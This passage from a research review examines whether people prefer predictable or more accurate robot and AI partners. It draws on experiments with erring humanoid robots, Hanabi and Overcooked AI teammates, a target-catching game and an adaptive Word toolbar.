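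Newer studies cover other kinds of contact. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) is an exploratory study in which people took a small object from a robot and put it in a container. It is about how their performance depends on when they can see which way round they will have to grasp the object. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* is about whether legible motion changes how people correct a robot. Neither study repeats the tea task or the secret mission with a larger group, so those two comparisons of what people prefer in shared physical work still rest on 32 participants.

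### Liking robots that get things wrong

People sometimes like a less predictable robot at least as much as a more predictable one. Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013), in *To Err is Human(-like)*, asked 62 people to unpack nine kitchen items for an imaginary friend who was moving house. A humanoid robot told them where each item belonged. One group heard only speech, while another also saw matching gestures. For the third group, 11 of the robot's 21 gestures contradicted its words, so that it might say "put it up there" while pointing down. All three groups heard the same spoken instructions, which were enough to complete the task.

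| Average result | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability of the robot (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Wish to live with the robot (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Humanlikeness of the robot (1 to 5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Own competence at the task (1 to 5) | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |
| Items put in the wrong place or set aside | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |

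People who saw the robot make mismatched gestures got about one item wrong each, compared with about one for every four people in the other groups. They noticed that they were doing badly, yet they gave the robot the highest ratings and were the most willing to live with it.

The evidence that mismatched gestures made the robot more likable is weaker than it looks from the averages. The robot was rated significantly higher with mismatched gestures than when it did not move at all, but that difference could come from gesturing itself. Comparing mismatched with matching gestures isolates the effect of the mismatch, and most of those differences in ratings were not significant. The difference in the wish to live with the robot was borderline (p = 0.05). The increase in errors was significant compared with both the matching gestures and the motionless robot.

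Salem and colleagues suggest that unpredictability made the robot seem alive. Several participants told the experimenter that it was "cheeky" or "trying to fool" them. People may instead have taken the gestures for mistakes and found an imperfect robot more human. The researchers did not ask how predictable the robot seemed, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017), in *To err is robot*, put the second idea to the test. In psychology, the "pratfall effect" is the finding that a blunder can make a person more attractive, perhaps because people who seem perfect also seem distant. Forty-five people answered questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and then built things from LEGO on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors in about 12 minutes. It interrupted people, fell silent for 15 seconds, repeated the word "yellow"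 as if stuck, failed to grasp what they handed it, and told them to throw three blocks on the floor. (Of the 19 whose videos the researchers could analyse, 17 threw the blocks and two bent down and placed them there.)

People who met the faulty robot gave it 4.30 out of 5 for likability, compared with 3.93 for the faultless one (p = 0.044). They did not rate it as significantly less intelligent or more humanlike. The researchers compared three scales, and the likability result would no longer be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. When they asked people about the mistakes, ten expressed positive feelings and seven negative ones. Seven also said they would like the faulty behaviour fixed, so some people may have enjoyed the errors without wanting to keep them.

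Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the consequences of the errors. Mirnig and colleagues point out that their robot's mistakes were unrelated to its ability to do the task. They also describe a 2016 experiment by Ragni and colleagues, in which people competed with a robot at reasoning and memory. People enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but they considered it less competent and less reliable, and did worse themselves. In online surveys by Lee and colleagues (2010) and Brooks and colleagues (2016), a robot's failure affected the service or the person dealing with it. People's ratings fell, but recovered somewhat if the robot did something to make up for the failure. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* cites further evidence that errors lower people's trust in a robot and their willingness to use it again.

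Salem's results fit this pattern only if people did not much mind the errors. That is plausible, since the kitchen belonged to an imaginary friend and a misplaced item would not inconvenience anyone. But the coordination explanation would not predict that people would do worse on a joint task and still like the robot. It can account for people's choice of a working partner, but not for everything they like about robots.

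Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. In the experiments by Salem and Mirnig, each participant met only one robot and rated how likable it was. Dragan and Fisac let people work with each robot and then asked which they preferred. To test whether people would also choose the robot they find most likable, researchers could let them work with both the matching and the mismatched robot. They could then ask which is more likable, followed by which one participants want as a partner when errors cost them money.

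People also saw intentions in confusing behaviour, whether or not they liked it. In the tea experiment, participants said the erratic robot had "tricked" them or had a mind of its own. One of Fisac's participants thought a robot was almost trying to trip them up. Salem's participants said much the same about a robot they liked. Unpredictability seems to make people think of a robot as somebody with plans. They may enjoy this when they are playing, but it is more likely to annoy them when they are trying to finish a job.

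### An adaptive robot and a steady one

A robot can also be unpredictable without making mistakes. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) varied the behaviour of a ball-shaped robot without adding deliberate mistakes. Sixteen people, most of them university staff and students with some experience of robots, spent about ten minutes with each of two versions. They had to work out how the robot explored a table and keep it from rolling off the open side.

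Both versions of the robot started with the same neural networks. The reactive version kept them fixed, so it mostly circled and nearly always turned left at a wall. The adaptive version kept updating them to seek varied experiences it could predict from its own past. Even so, it was hard for others to predict what it would do next once a person touched it.

None of the differences in ratings was significant. The adaptive robot tended to seem warmer but also to cause more discomfort, and the reactive one tended to seem more intelligent. The researchers had expected the adaptive robot to seem more intelligent because it could change its behaviour to get out of a pit in the table within 20 seconds, but this skill did not impress the participants. Some preferred the reactive robot because its behaviour was stable, which made it easier to keep on the table. It also went near the edge less often,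 so they may have preferred it as much because it needed less work as because it was predictable.

The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people like surprising robots. A follow-up, *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), does provide evidence that people see the adaptive robot as warmer. Participants in the preliminary study tended to find the reactive robot slightly more animated, but in the follow-up they found the adaptive one more animated.

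Warmth may matter a good deal. In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020), people's ratings of a robot's warmth and competence were the best predictors of whether they wanted to interact with it again. Similarly, *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) reports that observers' preferences for robot teams depended more on how warm and competent the teams seemed than on how well they performed. Teams whose robots kept further apart seemed more competent, but the robots' speed made no significant difference.

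These results make it harder to interpret a preference for a robot as a preference for predictability. A change in movement that makes a robot easier to predict may also make it seem more or less friendly or skilful. To isolate predictability, researchers would have to measure these impressions too. They would also have to separate perceived competence from measured task performance, since people may not notice the skills that engineers care about.

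### Small groups, short meetings and little danger

The tea task and the secret mission are well suited to detecting coordination effects because the same person works with every version of the robot, only the robot's movement changes, and the researchers can see whether the person guesses sooner and the team succeeds more often. The share of people who prefer a given robot is much less certain. If 12 of 14 participants prefer it, the share in the population they came from could plausibly be between 57% and 98%. For the 12 of 18 who preferred legible motion, the range is 41% to 87%.

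Groups this small also reveal little about differences between people. In the tea experiment, extroverts were less likely to prefer legible motion (a correlation of −0.49), although it helped them no less. Dragan and colleagues could not explain this and called for more research. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues also think personal taste plays a part, because their participants' suggestions varied so much.

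Participants had only brief contact with the robots. Salem's spent about five minutes with the robot, and the secret mission took about half an hour, including the questionnaires. Most of the people in Mirnig's experiment had never interacted with a robot, and the researchers think that some stayed patient because the technology was new to them. A robot that gets stuck on the word "yellow" may be funny once but unbearable if it keeps happening. The timing of errors can matter even within one meeting. In a 2015 experiment by Gompei and Umemuro, which Mirnig and colleagues describe, early speech errors could make a robot seem less sincere, while later ones could make it seem more familiar. Dragan and colleagues left open whether people who keep seeing legible motion come to expect it.

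The surprises in these experiments were also unusually orderly. In the editorial *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), including Salem and Mirnig, observe that researchers try to control every variable and create predictable storylines. Outside the laboratory, a robot may fail in ways nobody planned, and the person may not know whether the failure is harmless.

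These experiments were least able to test the safety-proxy explanation. Participants had little reason to fear a toy robot or a slow arm with an experimenter nearby, so equal safety ratings do not show how people would choose if a wrong guess could injure them. Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people do in an emergency. Mirnig and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues (2014) on simulated robots that guide people out of danger. After the robot's first error, people's attitude to it became much worse, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time.

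Real danger would also make predictability harder to measure. For the physical part of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 15 people used a game controller to steer a robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. In simulation, the researchers had paused the robot halfway to ask people what they thought it was doing. They left this out with the real arm, partly because stopping it mid-movement could put participants at risk. Instead, they asked participants how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it. The tea experiment gives reason to doubt that such answers show how well people predicted what the robot would do.

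## Experiments with AI partners in cooperative games

Cooperative computer games avoid some of the problems of experiments with robots. The program records every move, the score measures team performance, and researchers can recruit hundreds of players online. Players can't get hurt, so fear of injury can't explain any preference for a predictable partner, although a surprising move can still lose them points.

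### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

In Hanabi, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The two players build a pile for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. The team starts with eight hints and earns them back mainly by discarding. Playing a card that doesn't fit on any pile is a mistake, and the third mistake ends the game.

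The players may not communicate in any other way, so they have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose a player learns that one of her cards is red. The red pile has only a 1 on it, and she can see no other red cards. Only two of the nine red cards she can't see are 2s, so if she knows nothing else, playing the card would fail seven times out of nine. An experienced player may play it anyway, because her partner is unlikely to have used a hint on a useless card. Players call this kind of shared understanding a convention.

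Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated the chance that each card played would fail on a literal reading of the hints, then compared it with what happened. In 425 online games, human players failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicted.

They then looked at 2,040 games from an older study in which 228 people had played with AI partners. One partner, called Outer, gave informative hints without accounting for how the person would interpret them. The other two chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Going only by the literal meaning of the hints, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failure with all three partners, but people actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and as little as 14.4% of the time with the others. The gap between Outer and the others also appeared when the researchers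 compared games played by the same person.

Roboticists would call the second kind of hint more legible. The result supports the coordination explanation, since people did better with partners whose intentions they could work out. It doesn't show exactly why they did better, because a partner that mostly points to playable cards also helps someone who plays every card it points to without thinking about why. The analysis also doesn't include people's opinions of the three partners.

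A Hanabi agent can also do well by learning how people make decisions. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes an agent built around 12 things that human players consider, such as the value of discarding a safe card. Kantack first tuned it to imitate his own play, and it chose the same move as him 64% of the time. He then trained a second version to score well with the imitator. This version won a contest among seven agents, averaging 16.5 points with 21 human players. It no longer played like Kantack. For example, it put more weight on discarding, probably because it judged better than a person which cards were safe to lose. A model of the human partner therefore helped, but the best partner was not the one that played most like a person. The contest compared only scores, so it doesn't show which agent people liked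 best.

### The rule-based partner and the learned one

The 2021 Hanabi experiment paired people with SmartBot, whose rules include common human conventions, and Other-Play, a reinforcement-learning agent. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves tend to develop signals that nobody else understands. Other-Play's designers had changed its training to prevent this, and the agent had done very well with unfamiliar AI partners. Siu and colleagues therefore expected people to score higher with Other-Play and like it better.

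After a practice game, each of the 29 participants played three games with one partner and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They answered questions after every game and compared the two partners at the end. Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.71). The expected advantage of Other-Play did not appear, although the study could have missed a small difference because it had few players and their scores were still rising with practice.

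The difference in opinion was much clearer, with all 29 players preferring SmartBot, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. One got a headache from the stress of playing with Other-Play. Another thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable, and that Other-Play understood the rules but did not play like a teammate.

These players were poor judges of how much a partner helped them. Their ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate with it significantly. Many seem to have thought that Other-Play was bad at the game. If so, they chose the partner they thought was more competent, rather than knowingly choosing predictability over competence. That partner's familiar style may have made it seem more competent.

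Most of the players considered themselves experts, and these self-described experts were more likely to give up on Other-Play, perhaps because they already knew the conventions that SmartBot follows. More experienced players also scored significantly higher with SmartBot (r = 0.25). The correlation for Other-Play was slightly weaker and not significant (r = 0.19), but the difference is too small to show that experience mattered more with SmartBot.

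The two bots differed in more than predictability, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that people like predictable partners. SmartBot used conventions that people knew, and Other-Play made moves that looked like mistakes. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, suggests letting players ask Other-Play to explain a strange move, and expects that this would change their opinion completely. The agent would still play the same way, so if people liked it better, the reason would have to be that they understood its moves, or perhaps that they enjoyed getting an answer.

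### Learned partners that people liked

The larger Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues, with 241 players, shows that people don't dislike learned partners in general. The experiment used eight bots, including one that moved at random. Each person played four games with each of two bots, and the researchers excluded the first game with each bot from the analysis. Players earned $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score.

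Three of the learned bots used off-belief learning, a method that trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a simpler player had made them. At level 1, the imagined player moves at random, so the agent relies only on the literal content of hints. At each higher level, the agent assumes its partner plays like an agent one level below. These bots received some of the highest ratings, and the researchers conclude that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

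| Bot | Type | Score with a copy of itself (out of 25) | Variety of actions | Turns on which it discarded a card it knew was playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 2 | Learned | 23.4 | 2.82 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | Learned | 24.2 | 2.80 | 0.0% |
| Off-belief, level 1 | Learned | 21.3 | 2.76 | 0.1% |
| Other-Play | Learned | 23.9 | 2.74 | 0.1% |
| SmartBot | Rules | 23.3 | 2.73 | 0.4% |
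| Any-Play | Learned | 23.1 | 2.65 | 0.2% |
| HolmesBot | Rules | 20.7 | 2.56 | 0.5% |
| RandomBot | Random | 1.2 | 2.91 | 4.1% |

The comparison between SmartBot and Other-Play is less clear in the larger experiment than it was in 2021. Siu and colleagues describe the two bots' ratings in the larger experiment as comparable and say that this largely agrees with the earlier result, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier players' strong preference for SmartBot. One difference is that everyone in 2021 played with both bots and compared them directly, while many people who rated one of them in the larger experiment never played with the other.

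The off-belief results also show why we shouldn't assume that learned agents are unpredictable. An agent that acts on the literal content of the hints may be easy to follow, because its partner knows what the hints were. That may be why people liked these bots, but it is only a guess. The researchers measured liking by adding up answers to six statements, one of which was "The bot is predictable", so we can't tell from a high total how much predictability contributed to it.

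Without the random bot, the team's score correlated with this teamwork rating at only 0.20, which means that it accounted for about 4% of the variation. The variety of a bot's actions did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30, or about 9%. The researchers calculated variety as the entropy of the bot's actions in games with other AI agents:

$$H = -\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the fraction of the time the bot took action $x$, out of 20 possible actions. The result is zero for a bot that always takes the same action and about 3.0 for one that takes all 20 equally often.

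Entropy of this kind is a poor measure of predictability because it ignores the situation in which the bot acts. A bot that always plays the card its partner has just pointed to will use many different actions, yet its partner can predict every one of them. The ratings therefore don't show that people like unpredictable partners. Players also tended to give higher ratings to bots whose actions depended more on the state of the game. RandomBot had the most varied actions and the lowest ratings.

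The correlation also rests on only seven bots. As the table shows, the three with the most varied actions were the off-belief bots, so anything else they had in common could explain why people liked them. Siu and colleagues suggest that bots with more varied actions tend to have more sophisticated strategies in Hanabi. They expect people to prefer repetitive, predictable partners in some other tasks, such as manufacturing.

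### Moves that look plainly wrong

Siu and colleagues also counted two kinds of obvious mistake: discarding a card that was certain to be playable given the bot's information, and playing one that was certain not to be. Bots with a higher rate of the first mistake received lower ratings. In the fitted line, an increase of one percentage point in that rate went with a drop of nine points on the researchers' 35-point scale. That figure is an extrapolation, because no bot except RandomBot made the mistake on more than 0.5% of its turns.

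A button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" provides better evidence. Players could press it at any time and knew it would not change the bot's behaviour. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the bot had played a card, the bot already had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. In games between AI agents, none of the bots made this mistake on more than about 1.2% of its turns. Players evidently noticed these rare moves and objected to them.

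More than half of the players' complaints about played cards, and 87% of those about discards, concerned other moves. Some of those moves may have been good ones that the players did not understand, and others may have been subtler mistakes.

A blunder is usually surprising, so a dislike of blunders can look like a dislike of unpredictability. The difference between the two matters when a good move looks like a blunder. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake and later called genius. A human partner who saw such a move might lose trust in the agent before the move's value became clear. Siu and colleagues recommend training cooperative agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves in advance. Avoiding them could make the team worse at the game, while explaining them would keep the good moves and make them easier to anticipate.

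People may welcome surprise more in an opponent than in a partner. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played a competitive shooting game, and nine picked the opponents with the most adaptable tactics as the most human-like.

### A human partner for comparison

To test two new questionnaires about cooperation, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. After the two games with each partner, the students found out whether that partner was human and then gave their ratings.

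| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity of the partner | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Item closest to predictability | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The player's own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The learned agent came last by a wide margin, as the researchers had expected. They had also expected it to make more mistakes, because it had learned Hanabi by playing with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner often do badly with others. The low ratings could be a response to bad play, unpredictability or both. The players thought their own contribution was about the same with every partner, so they seem to have blamed the poor cooperation on the agent.

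Across the Hanabi games and other tasks with chatbots, ratings of cooperativity correlated at 0.74 with how competent the partner seemed, and almost as strongly, at 0.68, with a scale that covers how transparent, understandable and predictable it seemed. For the rule-based Hanabi agent, both correlations were 0.76. People who found a partner competent also tended to find it easy to understand, and the ratings alone can't show which impression came first.

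People found the human partner and the rule-based agent equally predictable but rated the human as slightly more cooperative, which suggests that predictability isn't all that makes a good partner. The difference was small, however, and could also have come from knowing that the partner was human.

### Knowing the settings and choosing them

The partners in all these Hanabi experiments played differently from one another, so researchers could not change a partner's predictability without changing other things too. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) solved much of this problem in *Controllable Complementarity* by using the same agent throughout and changing what people knew about it.

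The researchers used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and plate and deliver it. The AI cook had adjustable preferences. During training, the researchers gave it extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs and included the size of each in its input, so it learned to vary its behaviour with these numbers. People saw the numbers as settings (encourage, discourage or neutral) for two jobs, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes.

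Each of the 116 players cooked in two of five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with each of three versions of the partner:

- With *hidden* settings, players didn't know which jobs the partner preferred.
- With *fixed* settings, they could see its preferences but not change them.
- With *controllable* settings, they chose the preferences before each round and could see them while they played.

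After every round, players used a 21-point scale to rate how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner had been. The table shows how the average ratings differed between the versions, adjusted for the score, the settings and the kitchen.

| Comparison | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of hidden settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
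| Controllable instead of hidden settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Controllable instead of fixed settings | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.94 | +0.83 |

The first row shows the effect of letting players see the partner's settings. They found it more predictable but did not enjoy its company significantly more. The last row shows the effect of letting players who can already see the settings also choose them. They found the partner no more predictable, but they enjoyed it more and thought it more effective. If the researchers had compared only hidden settings with controllable ones, they could easily have concluded that people liked the partner because it was predictable.

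This experiment separates predictability from control more clearly than any of the other games. But predictability rose by less than two steps out of 21, so a large effect on enjoyment was unlikely, and the uncertainty in the estimate allows for a gain of up to about 0.6 steps. Some players may also have resented seeing an unhelpful setting that they could not change, which would hide some of the benefit of knowing what the partner would do. The experiment therefore shows that control had a larger effect on enjoyment, but not that predictability has no value.

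People had further reasons to value the controls, which let them divide the work as they liked. Someone who has chosen a setting may also judge the result more kindly. But a partner's ratings fell when it did not seem to follow its settings, and ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment fell further if the player had chosen those settings. Players' control was also limited because they could not redirect the partner during a round.

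Players chose which version of the partner they wanted for the last round in each kitchen. They earned a bonus for every dish, so the choice could affect their pay. The controllable partner was the most popular in every kitchen, even after the researchers adjusted for players' scores with each version.

### Did the cooks give up points for predictability?

The settings people chose for this last round are the best evidence from Overcooked that they may have accepted a worse result for predictability. McDonald and Gonzalez reasoned that a partner is easier to predict if it strongly prefers a single job. In three of the five kitchens, players favoured settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although other settings had scored as well or better on average. In a fourth kitchen, they were split between a narrow setting and one that encouraged everything, both of which scored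 below the best setting. In the fifth, the layout made the AI cook do all the jobs, and nearly everyone encouraged all of them.

Players lost no points by their choice if another setting scored only equally well. If another setting scored better, they may not have known, because they had tried the controls for only three rounds in that kitchen, whereas the researchers could compare everyone's average results. Each kitchen also had fewer than 50 players, since each person cooked in only two of the five.

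Players may have chosen the narrow settings to divide the work. If the partner handles the onions and leaves the deliveries alone, the cooks stay out of each other's way, and a player who likes delivering dishes gets to do it. A person could want this even if the partner were perfectly predictable under every setting. McDonald and Gonzalez inferred a preference for predictability from the narrowness of the settings, but did not test whether players could predict a specialised partner more accurately.

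Players may have been willing to lose a few points, but their choices don't establish this. A better test would show them the average score for each setting and pay them according to their score. If they still chose the narrow setting, they would be giving up money, and the researchers could then ask whether they did so for predictability, for a clear division of labour or because they enjoyed delivering soup.

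### Partners that get in the way

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a stronger case of people rejecting a partner that scored well. Their 287 participants each worked with an AI agent to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points, clicking on a target to send their marker to intercept it. The study used five agents that planned their routes with the same basic program but took account of the person in different ways. Each participant compared two of them, once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15.

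| Agent | How it treated the person's plans | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignored them | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoided targets the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stayed in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

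Ignorant scored the most points of any agent, while the people who played with it scored the fewest. With few targets, its teams had the highest combined score, yet people chose it in only a fifth of the comparisons. Teams with Omit scored almost as much, so players who preferred Omit gave up few points. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, but the difference was not significant. The participants received a flat payment, so choosing a weaker partner did not reduce their pay in either case.

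Participants did not seem to reject Ignorant because it was hard to understand. Their agreement with the statement "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between the agents. This is not surprising, because a marker on the screen always showed which target the agent was pursuing. People still had strong preferences even though the agents were about equally easy to understand, at least from one target to the next. With many targets, though, people's ratings of how well they understood each agent helped to predict which one they chose.

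People tended to reject an agent if its score was very different from their own, especially if it was ahead of them. Neither score by itself had a noteworthy effect on these choices. When there were few targets, people also tended to reject an agent that caught targets they were already pursuing, which the researchers called "steals". One participant liked an agent because it got out of the way even if it had been heading for the same target.

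A statistical model based on the events of the game predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing, and a model based on the questionnaire predicted more than 80%. Steals and unequal scores therefore explain only part of what participants wanted, and the researchers did not measure everything that might have annoyed participants.

Consideration is hard to separate completely from control and predictability. Clicking on a target made Omit leave it alone, which gave the person some control over the agent and let them predict that the target would still be there when they arrived. With Ignorant, a person could see what the agent was after but could not rely on keeping their own target. This suggests that people care more about whether a partner will interfere with what they are doing than about predicting everything it will do.

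People's choices also depended on the number of targets. When there were few, Bottom-Feeder left the valuable ones to the person and was the most popular agent. When there were many, it wasted time on targets that hardly mattered, and people rated it less competent and chose it less often, despite its consideration for them.

### When the best scorer is also the favourite

People sometimes prefer the partner they score higher with. McDonald and Gonzalez first compared their adjustable agent, its settings hidden and neutral, to an agent that had practised only with copies of itself. In four of the five kitchens, the 59 players in this experiment scored significantly higher with the adjustable agent, and most of them preferred it. In the fifth, it had no advantage in score or preference.

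*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports an even closer match between team scores and people's preferences. Sixty-six people played with three AI partners and ranked them by their experience of working together. The new agent's teams averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the other two, and 48 of the 66 players ranked it first. The agent predicts its partner's intentions, so people may have liked its considerate behaviour as well as the extra points, and they did not have to choose between the two.

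The size of the score gap between partners may explain why these results differ so much from the Hanabi ones. The two partners in the 2021 Hanabi study produced similar scores, so players had to judge them by something else. A score increase of more than a quarter is hard to miss. The weak link between score and preference in Hanabi may therefore not hold when partners' scores differ more.

The experiments that come closest to a conflict between performance and preference involve different qualities, and only some of them are about predictability:

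| Experiment | What people favoured | What the preference most likely concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, 29 players | The rule-based partner | Familiar conventions and an absence of strange moves; predictability is mixed with both |
| Hanabi, 241 players | Off-belief bots, and bots that rarely discarded playable cards | Visible blunders, and perhaps moves that people could follow |
| Hanabi, 94 students | The human and the rule-based agent | Apparent competence and predictability, which the experiment can't separate |
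| Overcooked, ratings and choice of partner | The controllable partner | Control, since seeing the settings had little effect by itself |
| Overcooked, choice of settings | A partner that specialised in one job | Predictability or a clear division of labour |
| Catching targets | Agents that gave way to the person | Consideration and a fair share of the points |

The coordination explanation fits much of this evidence, since conventions, specialised jobs and respect for the other player's targets all make it easier to act together. It fits less well with the wish for roughly equal scores, because an equal share doesn't raise the team's total. It can't explain why people enjoyed choosing the settings more than merely knowing them, unless the choice also helped them work together in ways the score didn't measure.

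The missing experiment would separate the effects of surprising moves from the effects of mistakes. Half the players could have a partner that makes surprising moves that turn out well, and the other half could have one that always makes the same obvious mistake in a certain situation. The second partner would be less competent but easier to predict, and players could learn to work around its mistake.

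## Experiments that vary predictability and accuracy separately

In the games where scores and preferences diverged, the partners usually differed in several ways at once. A *factorial* experiment avoids this problem by varying each property independently and testing every combination. Two levels of predictability and two of accuracy produce four versions of the agent. The two predictable versions are as accurate on average as the two unpredictable ones, so any difference between the pairs comes from predictability. Comparing the two more accurate versions with the two less accurate ones shows the effect of accuracy in the same way.

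Experiments that vary predictability and accuracy separately are the most direct test of a trade-off between them. One version of the agent is accurate but unpredictable and another is predictable but less accurate, so favouring either means giving up some predictability or some accuracy. The design can also show whether predictability matters more when an agent is often wrong.

### A toolbar that followed a rule or changed at random

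*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) varied the two separately in an experiment with 23 volunteers and a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed a picture of a button, which the participant had to find and click. The button was always in a pop-up menu, and sometimes also in a separate toolbar that held copies of eight buttons. After each click, the toolbar replaced at most one of its buttons.

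The researchers set the toolbar's accuracy, the share of the time it contained the button the person needed, to either 50% or 70%. The predictable toolbar showed the eight buttons the person had used most recently, while the unpredictable one changed at random. Everyone clicked 60 buttons with each of the four versions and then rated it.

Most participants could describe the rule afterwards. Eleven of the 23 spontaneously called a random toolbar "random", "confusing" or otherwise unpredictable, although people often assumed it was trying to help them.

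| Average result | Random, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task (seconds) | 196 | 199 | 176 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 3.86 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 5.05 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
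| Predictability (1 to 7) | 2.41 | 3.82 | 3.00 | 4.43 |

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, predictability did not matter more than accuracy for people's satisfaction or their use of the toolbar. People finished 23 seconds sooner with the random 70% toolbar than with the predictable 50% one. They also used the random toolbar more often when it could help, and found it more useful and less frustrating, though they noticed it was less predictable. Satisfaction was slightly higher with the random toolbar (4.64 against 4.41) and the feeling of control slightly lower (4.27 against 4.41), but neither difference was significant.

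Predictability raised people's satisfaction across all the ratings combined, and they felt more in control, but it had no significant effect on how fast they worked or how much they used the toolbar. This is some evidence that people like predictability for its own sake. They may also have found the predictable toolbar less tiring, which would be a practical benefit that task times did not measure.

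Eye tracking suggests why predictability did not save time. Researchers recorded where sixteen people looked during extra tasks. They checked the toolbar in vain 41% of the time when it was random and 34% of the time when it followed the rule. Checking it without knowing what was there would have failed about 40% of the time, so people seem to have used the rule to avoid some useless glances. But a useless glance takes only a moment, and according to the coordination explanation, predictability should matter little when a wrong guess does so little harm.

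Accuracy also made people feel more in control, even though nobody could control what the toolbars showed. People may therefore rate their control highly only because things are going well.

The experiment is small, and its result may not carry over to an agent that acts by itself. The toolbar only made suggestions, which people could ignore by using the ordinary menus, and it could not delete a file or send an email. The experiment also tested only two levels of accuracy, 20 percentage points apart, so it can't show whether a smaller improvement would also have made up for the randomness.

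### Predictability in points of accuracy

On average, 20 points of accuracy raised these users' rating by 0.70, and predictability raised it by 0.48. Predictability was therefore worth roughly 14 points of accuracy on that rating, assuming each point of accuracy raises it by the same amount.

| Rating | Improvement from predictability | Improvement from 20 points of accuracy | Predictability in points of accuracy |
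|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 1.00 | 0.86 | 23 |
| Satisfaction | 0.48 | 0.70 | 14 |
| Efficiency | 0.62 | 1.38 | 9 |
| Frustration | 0.28 | 1.22 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 0.18 | 1.22 | 3 |

These figures are very uncertain, since only 22 people's ratings remained and some of the improvements were not significant. But they vary so much between ratings that a single exchange rate between predictability and accuracy would be misleading even for this toolbar. In users' ratings of how much control they felt, predictability was worth more than the whole increase in accuracy, but in their ratings of the toolbar's usefulness it was worth almost nothing. Gajos and colleagues conclude that a gain in one property can't fully offset a loss in the other, because the two affect different aspects of satisfaction.

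The value of predictability may also depend on how accurate the toolbar is. At 50% accuracy, people were less frustrated when it followed a rule. At 70%, they were about equally frustrated either way. With so few participants, this difference could easily be chance, but it makes sense that knowing when a tool will fail matters mainly if it fails often.

### When a new error costs money

Mistakes cost more in the 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where a worker lost 16 cents for accepting one piece of bad advice from Marvin. Both updates raised Marvin's accuracy by five points, so the teams' results differed because of how well workers could tell when Marvin was wrong.

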